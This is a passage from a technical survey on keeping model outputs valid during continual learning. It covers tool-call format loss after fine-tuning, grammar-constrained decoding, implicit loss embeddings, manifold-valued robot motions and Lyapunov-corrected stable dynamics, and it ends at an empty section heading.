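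Saidzoda and colleagues scored the outputs twice to find out whether the model had lost the format or the skill. The strict scorer accepted only the model's native format, while the lenient one accepted any structured call. On the 145 requests that needed a call, strict accuracy fell from 76.6% to zero, but lenient accuracy fell only to 35.2%. So the model had lost the format and some of the skill, and a strict parser alone would have made the loss of skill look total. After a second pass, lenient accuracy fell to 10.3%.

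Fine-tuning on tool calls in both languages brought the tag back in 168 outputs and raised strict English accuracy to 77.2%. But when no tool was suitable for an English request, the model correctly made no call only 31.0% of the time, compared with 62.1% originally.

Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found a similar collapse and recovery in a much larger model. Fine-tuning on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics lowered its accuracy on one set of function-calling tests from 89.4% to 4.6%. Training on just 100 examples of tool use raised it to 83.8%, even though those examples used a different format and only one tool, a search engine for theorems. This quick recovery suggests that the mathematics training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. Here too, the recovered model called tools when it shouldn't. Its score on requests with no suitable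 tool had risen from 80.0% to 95.8% during the collapse, because it hardly ever called a tool. After the recovery, that score fell to 21.7%.

A model can also stop following format rules when it writes plain text. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised correctness on maths problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions such as using only lowercase letters. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025), a model trained to give up some tasks in favour of another wrote coherent reasoning on unrelated questions but often failed to end with one of the permitted options.

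Fine-tuning has the opposite effect when the new data contain the required format. In *From Language to Action in Arabic* (Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues, 2026), it reduced the share of Arabic function calls that failed to parse from 87% to less than 1%, and most of the remaining errors were errors of meaning. The model in *ProfVLM* (2025) assesses people's skill from video and must output a label and a commentary as JSON. Without fine-tuning, it did not follow the format. After one pass through the training data, every output had the label and 96.7% had the commentary. By the end of training, every output had both.

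These experiments show that ordinary training can teach a model a format or make it lose one. None of them tested a penalty on drift, so they don't show how well EWC or distillation would protect a format.

Direct measurements in continual learning are scarce. *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta, 2026) reports the closest, a small experiment that trained a Llama model on four groups of software tools in turn, then tested it on 440 calls from all four. It compared a version whose input included the earlier calls and responses in each conversation with one whose input did not.

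| Result after the fourth group | Without earlier calls | With earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 172 | 251 |
| Right tool, wrong or incomplete details | 121 | 76 |
| Wrong tool | 102 | 12 |
| Malformed or missing call | 45 | 101 |

The version with more correct calls also had more than twice as many malformed or missing ones, so selecting by accuracy would have favored the version that broke the format more often. But the experiment used a single random seed, and the more accurate version trained on 25% more tokens. The error counts cover only the end of training, so they don't show how many of the malformed calls had been well formed earlier. Other work reports accuracy alone. *TInR* (2026), for example, finds that accuracy on an earlier set of tools fell only from 60.55% to 58.29% after training on a new set with 50 replayed examples, but it doesn't separate malformed calls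 from well-formed but wrong ones.

Song and Lee combine accuracy and constraint satisfaction in one score, and they borrow a technique from continual learning to improve both. They treat the constraint as a task that training must not damage. Let $g$ be the average gradient of a loss that measures violations, and $\nabla L$ the gradient of the main loss. If the two conflict, meaning that $\nabla L \cdot g < 0$, they replace $\nabla L$ with

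$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\, g$$

which removes the part of the step that would increase violations. They tested this on language tasks without a sequence of changing data, where it matched or beat other ways of combining the two losses in various settings. It has the same limitation as other gradient methods, because it makes violations less likely without ruling them out.

### Masking the tokens that break the format

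Grammar-constrained decoding does rule them out, by changing how the model's output is chosen instead of how the model is trained. A grammar defines which complete texts are valid. At each step, a program called a checker does the following:

1. It reads the text so far and works out which parts are unfinished, such as an open bracket or half a number.
2. It finds every token after which some continuation would still lead to a valid text.
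3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
4. It allows the model to stop only if the text is already complete.

The model then draws a token from the remaining probabilities, and the process repeats. Bhat and colleagues illustrate this with sums such as 1+2 and (1+2)+3. After "1", the checker allows a plus sign, because "1+" can become "1+2", but blocks a closing bracket, because no bracket is open. After "(1", it allows the closing bracket. The model may stop after "1", which is a complete expression, but not after "1+".

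Checking tokens quickly is difficult because a model may have tens of thousands of them, and one token can contain half a word or several symbols. Practical checkers therefore prepare tables in advance, but earlier researchers found that some of these shortcuts let invalid texts through or blocked valid ones. Bhat and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to prove one checker correct, and in the process found and fixed a bug in its published design that could let the model stop partway through a symbol. The proof assumes, among other things, that spaces between symbols make no difference to the parser, which may not be true for languages such as Python.

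This proof's most useful feature for continual learning is that it assumes nothing about the model's parameters. The checker allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid text, whatever probabilities the model gives them. Further training can change which valid text the model writes, but it can't make a finished text invalid. However, *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the mask does not guarantee that generation ends, and that a length limit can cut a JSON object off halfway.

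### Well-formed calls with the wrong content

The mask depends only on whether a token can lead to a valid text, not on how likely the model is to write that text. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, and both can lead to valid outputs. Valid continuations have a total probability of 1% after A and 99% after B. If we sampled without the mask and discarded invalid outputs, 98.5% of the rest would start with B. With the mask, 60% start with A, and the model then has to continue in a way to which it had given a very low probability. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the general point that masked sampling differs from keeping only the valid outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) addresses the problem by training the model with the mask in place, using rewards for the complete output.

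As the model drifts, the mask overrides its choices more often. In the 200-position example, it would override at least one choice in 18% of outputs before the update and 45% after. All of the outputs would parse, including those in which the override led to a wrong answer.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how often valid outputs are wrong in models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Across a set of simple reasoning tasks, forcing the output to match a JSON format raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the accuracy of the answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In the clearest case, one model had to schedule 200 meetings. When the prompt asked for JSON but the format wasn't enforced, every call was valid and 91.5% were correct. Enforcing the format kept every call valid but lowered correctness to 48.0%. Nearly all of the failures were wrong durations that a calendar program would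 accept, such as 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting.

However, enforcing the format improved accuracy for one of the three models in the main test, because so many of its unconstrained outputs were malformed. Ray recommends letting a model work out the answer freely and enforcing the format only when it writes the result.

A grammar can also exclude something the task needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) investigated a business system whose models stopped searching the web whenever their answers had to be JSON. The grammar described only the final answer, so the mask blocked the tag that starts a tool call. The answers were still valid JSON, but one model returned empty lists and another filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results". The models searched again once they could call tools first, with the grammar applied only to the final answer.

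Even if a grammar permits the right call, it doesn't ensure that the model chooses a suitable tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives examples from a fine-tuned model that had learned to call any tool whose topic matched the request. In one, the model called a mortgage calculator when asked for compound interest.

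## Surrogate losses that learn in one space and decode into the valid set

In both a language model with a grammar mask and a parser with tree search, a network produces scores and a separate step uses them to pick an output from the valid set. The same design can keep a robot's hand on a sphere. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it may let EWC, distillation and replay handle constrained outputs, but note that no one has demonstrated this yet.

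In the general form of this method, the network trains on a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise than the true loss. The network predicts points in a flat space, where averages and squared distances can be used without difficulty. A decoding step then maps each prediction to a member of the valid set.

### Encode, learn, decode

Ciliberto, Rosasco and Rudi (2020), in *A General Framework for Consistent Structured Prediction with Implicit Loss Embeddings*, worked out when this design gives good answers. Let $\Delta(z, y)$ be the loss for giving output $z$ when the correct label is $y$. Their framework applies to any loss that has the form

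$$\Delta(z, y) = \langle \psi(z), \varphi(y) \rangle$$

The brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The function $\varphi$ encodes a label as a vector, and $\psi$ does the same for a possible output. Ciliberto and colleagues call this an implicit loss embedding. The method then has three steps:

1. Encode every training label $y_i$ as $\varphi(y_i)$.
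2. Train a model $g$ to predict the encoded labels by least squares, which means minimising the average of $|g(x_i) - \varphi(y_i)|^2$.
3. For a new input $x$, decode the prediction by searching the valid set $V$ for the output with the lowest predicted loss:

$$f(x) = \underset{z \in V}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \langle \psi(z), g(x) \rangle$$

Suppose the mushroom app only has to answer "edible" or "poisonous". Calling a poisonous mushroom edible has a loss of 100, the opposite mistake has a loss of 1, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. The true labels "edible" and "poisonous" are encoded as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each possible answer is encoded as a vector of its losses when the mushroom is edible and when it is poisonous, so "edible" becomes $(0, 100)$ and "poisonous" becomes $(1, 0)$. If the model predicts $(0.9, 0.1)$ for a photograph, the predicted loss is $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ for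 "edible" and $0.9$ for "poisonous", so the app answers "poisonous". If both mistakes had the same loss, decoding would pick the label with the highest score, as an ordinary classifier does.

The method works because the best least-squares prediction for an input, $g^*(x)$, is the mean of the encoded labels that occur with that input. An inner product with a mean is the mean of the inner products, so $\langle \psi(z), g^*(x) \rangle$ equals the expected loss of answering $z$.

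The search in step 3 considers only valid outputs, so the result is valid whatever $g$ predicts, even after a badly botched update.

Continual learning methods would operate in step 2. Their quadratic penalties and weighted averages blend old and new targets, which does not make outputs invalid when done in the surrogate space, because the decoder still maps an average of encoded labels into the valid set. The ideal prediction is itself such an average.

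### From surrogate error to true loss

A decoded output can still be a bad answer, so we also need to know how errors in $g$ affect the true loss. Let $\mathcal{E}(f)$ be the expected true loss of the decoded model and $\mathcal{R}(g)$ the expected squared error in the surrogate space, with stars marking the best possible functions. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{E}(f) - \mathcal{E}(f^*) \ \le\ 2c\,\sqrt{\mathcal{R}(g) - \mathcal{R}(g^*)}$$

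Here $c$ is the length of the longest vector $\psi(z)$, after scaling the encoding so that no $\varphi(y)$ is longer than 1.

The proof resembles the argument about margins for the mushroom labels. Suppose the prediction for one input is a distance $\delta$ from the ideal vector. The predicted loss of every candidate is then wrong by at most $c\delta$. This error can make the chosen candidate look better than it is by up to $c\delta$ and the best candidate look worse than it is by the same amount, so the true loss of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best by at most $2c\delta$. Averaging over all inputs gives the square root.

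The theorem has three main conditions. The loss must have an implicit embedding, the valid set must be closed and bounded so that a best output exists, and decoding must find that output. The condition on the loss is mild, since it holds for every loss between finite sets and for smooth losses on bounded regions.

The theorem assumes nothing about how $g$ was trained, so it also covers a model that has learned several tasks in turn. Applied to an old task $A$, it gives a limit on forgetting. Let $e_A$ be the root-mean-square distance between the old model's vectors and the ideal ones on task $A$'s inputs, and let $d$ be the root-mean-square drift of the vectors on those inputs since then. The distance from the new vectors to the ideal ones is at most $e_A + d$, so

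$$\mathcal{E}_A(f_{\text{new}}) - \mathcal{E}_A(f^*) \ \le\ 2c\,(e_A + d)$$

This gives functional regularisation a justification it lacked for constrained outputs. Decoding ensures that outputs are valid, and a penalty that keeps $d$ small limits the average loss.

Ciliberto and colleagues also show that the decoded model approaches the best possible one as the training data grow. In the worst case they consider, the bound on the excess loss shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ examples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. These results assume that the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, an assumption that continual learning drops.

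### The circle with decoding

For two points $z$ and $y$ on a circle of radius 1, the squared distance is

$$|z - y|^2 = 2 - 2\, z \cdot y$$

The constant 2 doesn't affect which output is best, so we can drop it and use the encodings $\varphi(y) = y$ and $\psi(z) = -2z$, which give $c = 2$. The model predicts a vector $g$ in the plane, and decoding returns the point on the circle in the same direction, $g/|g|$.

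In the earlier example, a penalty of weight $k = 9$ produced the blend $(0.9, 0.1)$. This decodes to the valid point $(0.994, 0.110)$, which is 6.3 degrees from the old target. With $k = 1$, the decoded point is at 45 degrees, halfway round the arc. For its value of $k$, each decoded point has the lowest penalised loss of any point on the circle, because the loss equals $(1+k)$ times the squared distance from the blend, plus a constant, and the decoded point is the one nearest to the blend.

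Without decoding, keeping violations small required a $k$ so large that the model could learn almost nothing. The decoded output is valid for every $k$, so a designer can choose $k$ purely to balance new learning against forgetting. That balance remains difficult. With $k = 9$, for example, the output moves only 6.3 of the 90 degrees toward the new target.

When a vector is short, a small drift can greatly change the decoded output. The vectors $(0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0)$ are only 0.02 apart, but they decode to opposite sides of the circle. If a vector of length $\ell$ drifts by $\delta < \ell$, its direction can turn by up to $\arcsin(\delta/\ell)$. A drift of 0.05 turns a vector of length 1 by at most 2.9 degrees, but it can turn one of length 0.1 by 30 degrees. If the drift exceeds the length, the output can end up anywhere on the circle.

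The theorem allows such flips because it bounds the loss, not how far the output moves. If the mean target for an input really is $(0.01, 0)$, the targets must disagree so much that every point on the circle is a poor answer. The expected squared distance to the target is 1.98 from $(1, 0)$ and 2.02 from $(-1, 0)$. Switching to the wrong side therefore hardly changes the loss, but if the circle has a radius of 1 metre, it moves a robot's hand 2 metres.

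Continual training can itself shorten the vectors. Suppose the output starts at $(1, 0)$, the target for the same input alternates between $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and each update adds nine tenths of the old vector to one tenth of the target. The vector shrinks towards zero, and from the 29th update onwards every update flips the decoded output to the opposite side. By then each update moves the vector by only about 0.1, so a penalty for moving away from the latest vector would not be unusually large.

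### Learning the angle instead

The model could more simply predict the angle, which also makes every output valid because every angle corresponds to a point on the circle. But 350 degrees and 10 degrees are only 20 degrees apart, and their ordinary average is 180 degrees, on the far side of the circle.

In continual learning, the old target might be 350 degrees and the new one 10 degrees. The table compares two models trained with the same penalty, one that learns the angle directly and one that learns a vector and decodes it into an angle.

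| Penalty weight $k$ | Learning the angle | Learning a vector and decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 0° |
| 9 | 316° | 352° |
| 99 | 347° | 350° |

With $k = 9$, the angle model moves 34 degrees in the wrong direction. Relabelling 350 degrees as −10 would fix this pair, but the same problem would appear at 180 degrees, where 179 and −179 are neighbours. The angle model minimises squared differences between numbers, which don't match distances on the circle. An implicit loss embedding avoids this mismatch because it derives the encoding from the loss that matters.

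### Logarithmic and exponential maps

Angles measured from a well-chosen starting point can still be useful, and robotics has a version of them for other curved sets. At any point $p$ of a manifold, there is a flat tangent space that touches it there, like a sheet of card resting on a ball. Two maps connect the flat space to the manifold. For a sphere of radius 1 they are

$$\operatorname{Exp}_p(v) = \cos|v|\; p + \sin|v|\, \frac{v}{|v|}, \qquad \operatorname{Log}_p(y) = \theta\, \frac{y - \cos\theta\; p}{|y - \cos\theta\; p|}$$

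where $\theta$ is the angle between $p$ and $y$. The exponential map treats the vector $v$ as directions for a walk: start at $p$, set off in the direction of $v$, and follow the surface for a distance $|v|$. The logarithmic map does the reverse, giving the direction and distance of the shortest route from $p$ to $y$. A model can therefore learn vectors in the flat space and decode them with the exponential map, which always gives a point on the sphere.

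The result depends on the base point $p$. On the circle, with the base at 0 degrees, the logarithmic map turns 350 and 10 degrees into −10 and 10, and their average is correctly 0. With the base at 180 degrees, it turns them into 170 and −170. Their average is again 0, but it now decodes to 180 degrees.

Even on one side of a sphere, the flat space distorts distances far from the base point $p$. If two points are each 10 degrees from $p$ in perpendicular directions, the flat space puts them 14.14 degrees apart, and the true distance is 14.11 degrees. If each is 90 degrees from $p$, the flat distance is 127 degrees, but the true distance is 90.

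On a sphere, the exponential map never increases distances, so the decoded output moves no farther than the vector drifts. This removes the problem with short vectors. But targets on either side of the point opposite $p$ now have very different encodings, and training may blend these into a vector that decodes near $p$, on the opposite side of the sphere from the targets.

No encoding avoids both problems. Suppose a circle had a continuous encoding into a flat space and a continuous decoding from all of that space back to the circle. Gradually shrinking the encoded vectors to zero and decoding them at each step would then contract the circle to a single point while staying within the circle, which is impossible. The same holds for a sphere. A designer can only choose where a jump occurs, and should put it where no outputs are needed.

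### Polishing an exercise ball

Duan, Batzianoulis and colleagues used implicit loss embeddings to teach robots motions on curved surfaces (manifolds) in *A Structured Prediction Approach for Robot Imitation Learning* (2023). A person demonstrates a motion several times, and the researchers summarise the demonstrations as a series of average points $\mu_n$ on the manifold, with a spread around each one. They do this with a 2017 method by Zeestraten and co-workers, which fits Gaussian distributions to data on a manifold. Each distribution has its centre on the manifold and its spread in the tangent space at that centre. According to Duan and colleagues, that method handles curved outputs but can't adapt a learned motion to pass through new points.

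To find the hand's position at time $x$, the method gives each stored point a weight $\alpha_n(x)$, which depends on how similar its time is to $x$, and solves

$$\underset{\mu \in \mathcal{M}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_n \alpha_n(x)\, \operatorname{dist}^2(\mu_n, \mu)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the surface and the distance runs along it. The encodings don't appear in this formula. Ciliberto and colleagues show that the weighted sum of losses gives the same answer as the inner product, so a program never has to compute the encodings, which may have infinitely many dimensions.

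The program solves this by moving over the surface in small steps. At each point $\mu$, it takes a downhill step $p$ in the tangent plane, then returns to the sphere by rescaling $\mu + p$ to the sphere's radius. Every intermediate point is therefore on the sphere, so stopping early gives a less accurate but still valid point.

Duan and colleagues compared their method with three others on letters drawn in a plane. Its error in the average path was 40% to 56% of the next best method's. But a plane imposes no constraint, so the improvement isn't evidence that decoding helps. They also tested the method on a simulated sphere 1 cm in radius, using four U-shaped demonstrations. It reproduced the motion and adapted it to pass through a new point. They reported no error figures for the sphere and didn't compare the method with others there, because researchers had rarely tried to adapt motions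 on curved surfaces.

In another simulation, the surface was a tube whose width varied along its length. The method described each point by its distance from the axis, its height and its angle around the axis. These three numbers can also describe points off the tube. Decoding keeps the angle valid but doesn't make the distance match the tube's radius at that height, so whether the output stays on the tube depends on how accurate the prediction is.

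A physical KUKA robot arm learned to polish an exercise ball 30 cm in radius from four demonstrations in which a person guided the arm by hand. It followed the ball's surface, returned to its path after someone lifted the arm, and adapted to new start, middle and end points. The planned path lay exactly on the sphere, but the tool sometimes deviated slightly from the ball. Duan and colleagues think errors in measuring the ball and in following the planned path may be the causes. They don't report how large the deviations were.

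This method adapts to new points in a way close to continual learning. It adds each new point to the original data with extra weight and recomputes all the $\alpha_n$, which amounts to replay with every old example in the buffer. The examples show that new points and old data can be combined in the surrogate space while the planned path stays on the sphere, but they don't cover the case where most of the old data are gone.

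### Adding demonstrations one at a time

*Incremental Learning of Full-Pose Via-Point Movement Primitives on Riemannian Manifolds* (Daab, Jaquier and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case. It describes a system that learns a library of hand motions from demonstrations that arrive one by one, and keeps only a fixed amount of information about each motion. The system stores the hand's orientation in each motion as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must add up to 1, so valid orientations lie on a sphere in four-dimensional space.

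An earlier version of the motion model learned three of the four numbers and calculated the fourth from the constraint. Daab and colleagues avoid this kind of normalisation because it is known to make models inaccurate. They start from the shortest path between the start and end poses, and describe the shape of the motion as a vector $f$ in the tangent space at each point $h$ of that path. The pose is then

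$$y = \operatorname{Exp}_h(f)$$

so it is valid for any $f$. The shape depends on a list of weights $w$, and these lie in a flat space where averaging is safe. After $n$ demonstrations with average weights $\hat{\mu}_n$, a new one with weights $w_{n+1}$ gives

$$\hat{\mu}_{n+1} = \frac{n\,\hat{\mu}_n + w_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

This is exactly the average the system would have computed from all the demonstrations together. A similar formula updates the spread, and a weighted average merges two motions into one.

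The start and end orientations lie on the sphere itself, so a plain average won't do for them. For these, each new demonstration $x_{n+1}$ moves the current estimate $\hat{q}_n$ part of the way along the surface:

$$\hat{q}_{n+1} = \operatorname{Exp}_{\hat{q}_n}\!\left( \tfrac{1}{n+1} \operatorname{Log}_{\hat{q}_n}(x_{n+1}) \right)$$

If three demonstrations have an average direction of 0 degrees on a circle and the fourth points to 20 degrees, the estimate moves a quarter of the way, to 5 degrees. On a curved surface, this running estimate can differ slightly from the average computed from all the data at once, but it converges to that average as demonstrations accumulate.

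The system can also split a motion when it turns out to combine two different ones. The split can't be exact because the original demonstrations are gone. It relies on the assumptions that the latest demonstration is typical of one of the two motions and that both had contributed equally until then. Daab and colleagues tested all of this on recordings of people's hand movements. The table shows how far the learned weights differed from those computed with all the demonstrations, with separate figures for the two motions after a split.

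| Operation | Difference in position | Difference in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and improving a motion | $4.6 \times 10^{-15}$ mm | below detection |
| Merging two motions | $4.0 \times 10^{-15}$ mm | $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ degrees |
| Splitting a motion | 22.5 and 39.0 mm | 3.2 and 6.7 degrees |
| Leaving it unsplit | 34.1 and 68.2 mm | 4.9 and 9.9 degrees |

The differences in the first two rows are rounding errors. Learning these operations incrementally loses nothing, and every orientation stays valid. This is the strongest evidence for the surrogate approach to continual learning, although it comes from a setting where forgetting is easy to avoid. Each motion has its own stored numbers, so learning to sweep can't degrade cutting, as it could in a network with shared parameters. Daab and colleagues also specified which operation to perform at each point, and did not run the learned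 motions on a robot.

### EWC, distillation and replay in the surrogate space

EWC has a good theoretical case when the model is linear. Suppose $g(x) = Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix of parameters, and let $W_A$ be the least-squares solution for task $A$. The loss on task $A$'s $n$ examples is then exactly

$$L_A(W) = L_A(W_A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |(W - W_A)\,x_i|^2$$

The last term is a quadratic penalty on parameter changes. Computing it requires only the average products of the input's entries, which take the same space however many examples there are. With this penalty in place of the old data, training on task $B$ gives the same result as training on both tasks together, and decoding then makes the outputs valid.

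Standard EWC falls short of this because it keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, and the equation is only approximate for a neural network. The surrogate loss may still help. Mitchell and colleagues note that the usual classification loss is a poor fit for EWC because its curvature isn't constant. A squared error has constant curvature with respect to the network's output, though not its parameters.

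A demonstration with EWC would have to show that a network's vectors drift little compared with their length over a long sequence of tasks. It should measure the distance along the surface from the decoded output to the correct one rather than count violations, because even a network with random parameters has none after decoding. It should report the worst cases as well as the average, because with a root-mean-square drift of 0.05, about one vector in 400 could still shrink from length 1 to zero.

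Distillation preserves more information if the new model copies the old model's predicted vectors rather than its decoded outputs. If the old model predicts $(0.3, 0)$, which decodes to $(1, 0)$, copying the decoded output would teach the new model to be certain where the old one was not. Copying the vectors also fits the bound on forgetting, which depends on how far the vectors drift. However, the bound covers all of the old task's inputs, while distillation compares the models only on its anchor points. An experiment would therefore need to measure drift on old inputs that were not anchor points, especially where the vectors are short.

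The only change replay needs is to encode the stored labels. The polishing robot's method already does this with all of its old data, so the open question is how well a small buffer works for a network with shared parameters. The encoding also has to be consistent. For example, a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so a buffer that contains both signs can train the network towards a vector near zero.

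For all three methods, decoding would keep outputs valid both during and after an update. A robot that learns while it works could lose most of its accuracy in a stability gap, and its outputs would still stay on the sphere. But its hand might jump from one side to the other, so a test would have to record how the decoded output moves at every training step.

The choice of baseline would matter too. On a sphere with ordinary squared distance, the surrogate method is the same as training a normal network and projecting its output onto the nearest valid point. An experiment in that setting could show that decoding helps, but not that the surrogate loss adds anything to projection. Losses that penalize some errors more than others, or that measure distance along the surface, would give a more informative comparison.

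### What decoding needs

The designer has to know the valid set. If the estimated centre of the exercise ball is wrong by 5 mm, some decoded points will be 5 mm off the real surface, however good the network is. Ciliberto and colleagues leave for future work the problem of learning the valid set from examples.

When the valid set is known, it can be easy to change, because the ideal vector $g^*(x)$ is an average of encoded labels and doesn't depend on which outputs are currently allowed. If a new obstacle makes part of the sphere unsafe, the designer can remove that part from the decoder's search without retraining the network. An EWC penalty or a replay buffer provides no comparable way to add a new constraint.

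Decoding each point separately isn't enough when the constraint applies to a whole motion. Suppose the post in the earlier example, where the blend of two demonstrations runs straight through it, is 10 cm wide. If decoding moves each point to the nearest free position, two successive points 1 mm on either side of the centre would end up on opposite sides of the post, and the hand can't move between them without going through or around it. Preventing this would require a valid set of complete paths, which would make decoding as hard as planning a motion. Decoding each velocity separately also doesn't make a motion converge to its goal, which is why that problem calls for stable motion models.

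The difficulty of decoding depends on the loss as well as the set. A sentence of 20 words has about $5 \times 10^{24}$ possible dependency trees, but a search algorithm finds the best one quickly because the score of a tree is a sum over its links. Twenty documents have only about $2 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, yet finding the order that disagrees least with a set of weighted pairwise preferences is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If a program returns an output whose predicted loss is within $\eta$ of the minimum, the output is still valid, but the bound on the excess loss grows by $\eta$.

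The method can also be too slow or need too much memory. Decoding on a sphere takes a single division with ordinary squared distance, but many small steps with distance along the surface, which Duan and colleagues say prevents their method from running on the fly. The version that avoids computing the encodings has to keep every training label, and its standard training procedure takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. A network that predicts an explicit encoding is more practical for continual learning because it does not have to keep old examples after training.

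## Correcting the output inside the model or at run time

A designer can let a network produce an ordinary output and then change it just enough to satisfy the constraint, instead of decoding from a separate space. This correction can be built into the model as its last step, so that training measures the loss on the corrected output, or added after training as a filter.

The choice affects how good the valid output is. Suppose two robot arms push a crate, and their combined force must not exceed 10 newtons. The task would go best with 8 newtons from the left arm and 4 from the right, and errors on the left arm matter more:

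$$\text{loss} = 4\,(y_1 - 8)^2 + (y_2 - 4)^2$$

A network trained without the limit learns $(8, 4)$, and a filter moves this to the nearest permitted point, $(7, 3)$, where the loss is 5. A network trained with the correction in place can learn to produce $(7.6, 2.4)$, which is also permitted and has a loss of 3.2.

In both cases, as with decoding, the output stays valid however later training changes the network's parameters.

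### A quantity that has to fall

Correcting one velocity at a time is harder when the whole motion has to reach a goal, as in the example of the hand that stalled halfway along a rail. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) solves this by training two networks together. One predicts a velocity $\hat f(x)$ for each position $x$. The other computes a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a landscape whose lowest point is the goal.

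The gradient $\nabla V$ points uphill, and a hand moving with velocity $f$ changes its height at the rate $\nabla V \cdot f$. The model requires this rate to be at most $-\alpha V$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and corrects any velocity that breaks the rule:

$$f(x) = \hat f(x) - \nabla V(x)\,\frac{\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\nabla V(x)\cdot \hat f(x) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{|\nabla V(x)|^2}$$

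ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The formula therefore keeps a velocity that already descends fast enough. Otherwise, it changes only the uphill or downhill part, by just enough to reach the required rate. The height then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$.

In the rail example, $V = x^2$, where $x$ is the distance to the goal in metres, and $\alpha = 0.02$ per second. The rule requires the hand to approach the goal at a speed of at least 1% of the remaining distance per second. At the halfway mark, 1 metre from the goal, later training had changed the velocity from 1 cm per second forwards to 1 cm per second backwards. The correction restores it to 1 cm per second forwards. The hand no longer stalls, although at the minimum speed it takes 69 seconds to halve the remaining distance.

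With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same $V$, the minimum speed at the halfway mark would be 5 cm per second, so even a perfectly trained model could not go any slower for the delicate object there.

The landscape must have no other low points, because the hand could get stuck in one and the formula breaks down where $\nabla V$ is zero. Manek and Kolter therefore use a type of network whose output is always a convex function of its input, shift it so that $V$ is zero at the goal, and add a small multiple of $|x|^2$. They prove that every motion then converges to the goal for any bounded weights, even before training. Earlier methods that only penalised a rising $V$ during training gave little guarantee for positions outside the training data.

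### Twenty-six motions from one small network

*Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) combines this correction with continual learning. The system uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the parameters of another network. For each motion, the hypernetwork takes a task embedding, a short list of numbers learned in training, and outputs all the parameters of that motion's velocity network and Lyapunov function. After learning a motion, the system keeps the embedding and discards the demonstrations.

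The hypernetwork's own parameters $h$ are shared by all the motions, so they need protection. While the system learns task $m$, it minimises

$$L_m + \frac{\beta}{m-1}\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}\big|H(e_l;\,h^*) - H(e_l;\,h+\Delta h)\big|^2$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on the new motion, $H(e_l; h)$ is the list of parameters generated from the embedding $e_l$, and $h^*$ is the hypernetwork before the new task. This is functional regularisation with the stored embeddings as anchor points, except that the "outputs" are the parameters of other networks.

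$\Delta h$ is the step that training on the new task alone would produce. Because the penalty includes this step, it isn't zero at the start of a new task, unlike EWC's penalty. That might reduce the stability gap, but the experiments tested models only at the end of each task.

Auddy and colleagues also added a clock that runs from 0 to 1 during a motion. Without it, the velocity depends only on position, so the model can't follow a path that crosses itself in two directions, as some handwritten letters do. Manek and Kolter's theorem does not directly cover the version with a clock, because it concerns a state that settles at zero, while the clock settles at 1. The tests of convergence are therefore important. (The paper also prints $\alpha V$ outside the ReLU, which would alter velocities that need no correction. Manek and Kolter have it inside, and *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable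 Invariant Sets* (2020) gives an equivalent formula.)

The main experiment used 26 two-dimensional motions from LASA, a standard collection of demonstrations. Auddy and colleagues trained seven kinds of model, each with and without the correction, on the motions in turn, and repeated everything five times. After each motion, they tested the model on that motion and all the earlier ones. Without the correction, the smallest model, a hypernetwork that generates parameters in pieces, had high errors after the ninth motion and retained only a few motions. With the correction, it retained all 26 and reproduced them about as accurately as a separate network for each motion.

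Their explanation is that the correction leaves less to learn. An untrained model with the correction already moves to the goal, so training only has to reproduce the shape of the path. Many motions end in a nearly straight approach to the goal, and with the correction, that part needs few parameters.

In a second experiment, several of these motions were combined into single motions with 8, 16 or 32 dimensions, and models learned ten of the combined motions in turn. The table averages the results over the three sizes. After each task, the models were tested on both old and new motions. Accuracy is the share of all these tests in which the path was close enough to the demonstration. Remembering is 1 if a model loses no accuracy on a motion after learning it, and 0 if it loses all its accuracy.

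| Method | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Remembering without correction | Remembering with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each motion | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replay of all old data | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Larger hypernetwork | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Small hypernetwork | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Plain sequential training | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

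The small hypernetwork hardly forgot anything here even without the correction, so its gain in accuracy must have come mostly from learning each motion better in the first place. On the 26 LASA motions, the correction also reduced forgetting.

The penalty compares every earlier motion at each training step, so each new task takes longer to train than the last. Comparing only one randomly chosen earlier motion per step avoids this. This worked equally well on a sequence of nine robot tasks, but the results on the 26 LASA motions varied much more.

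### Reaching the goal by the wrong path

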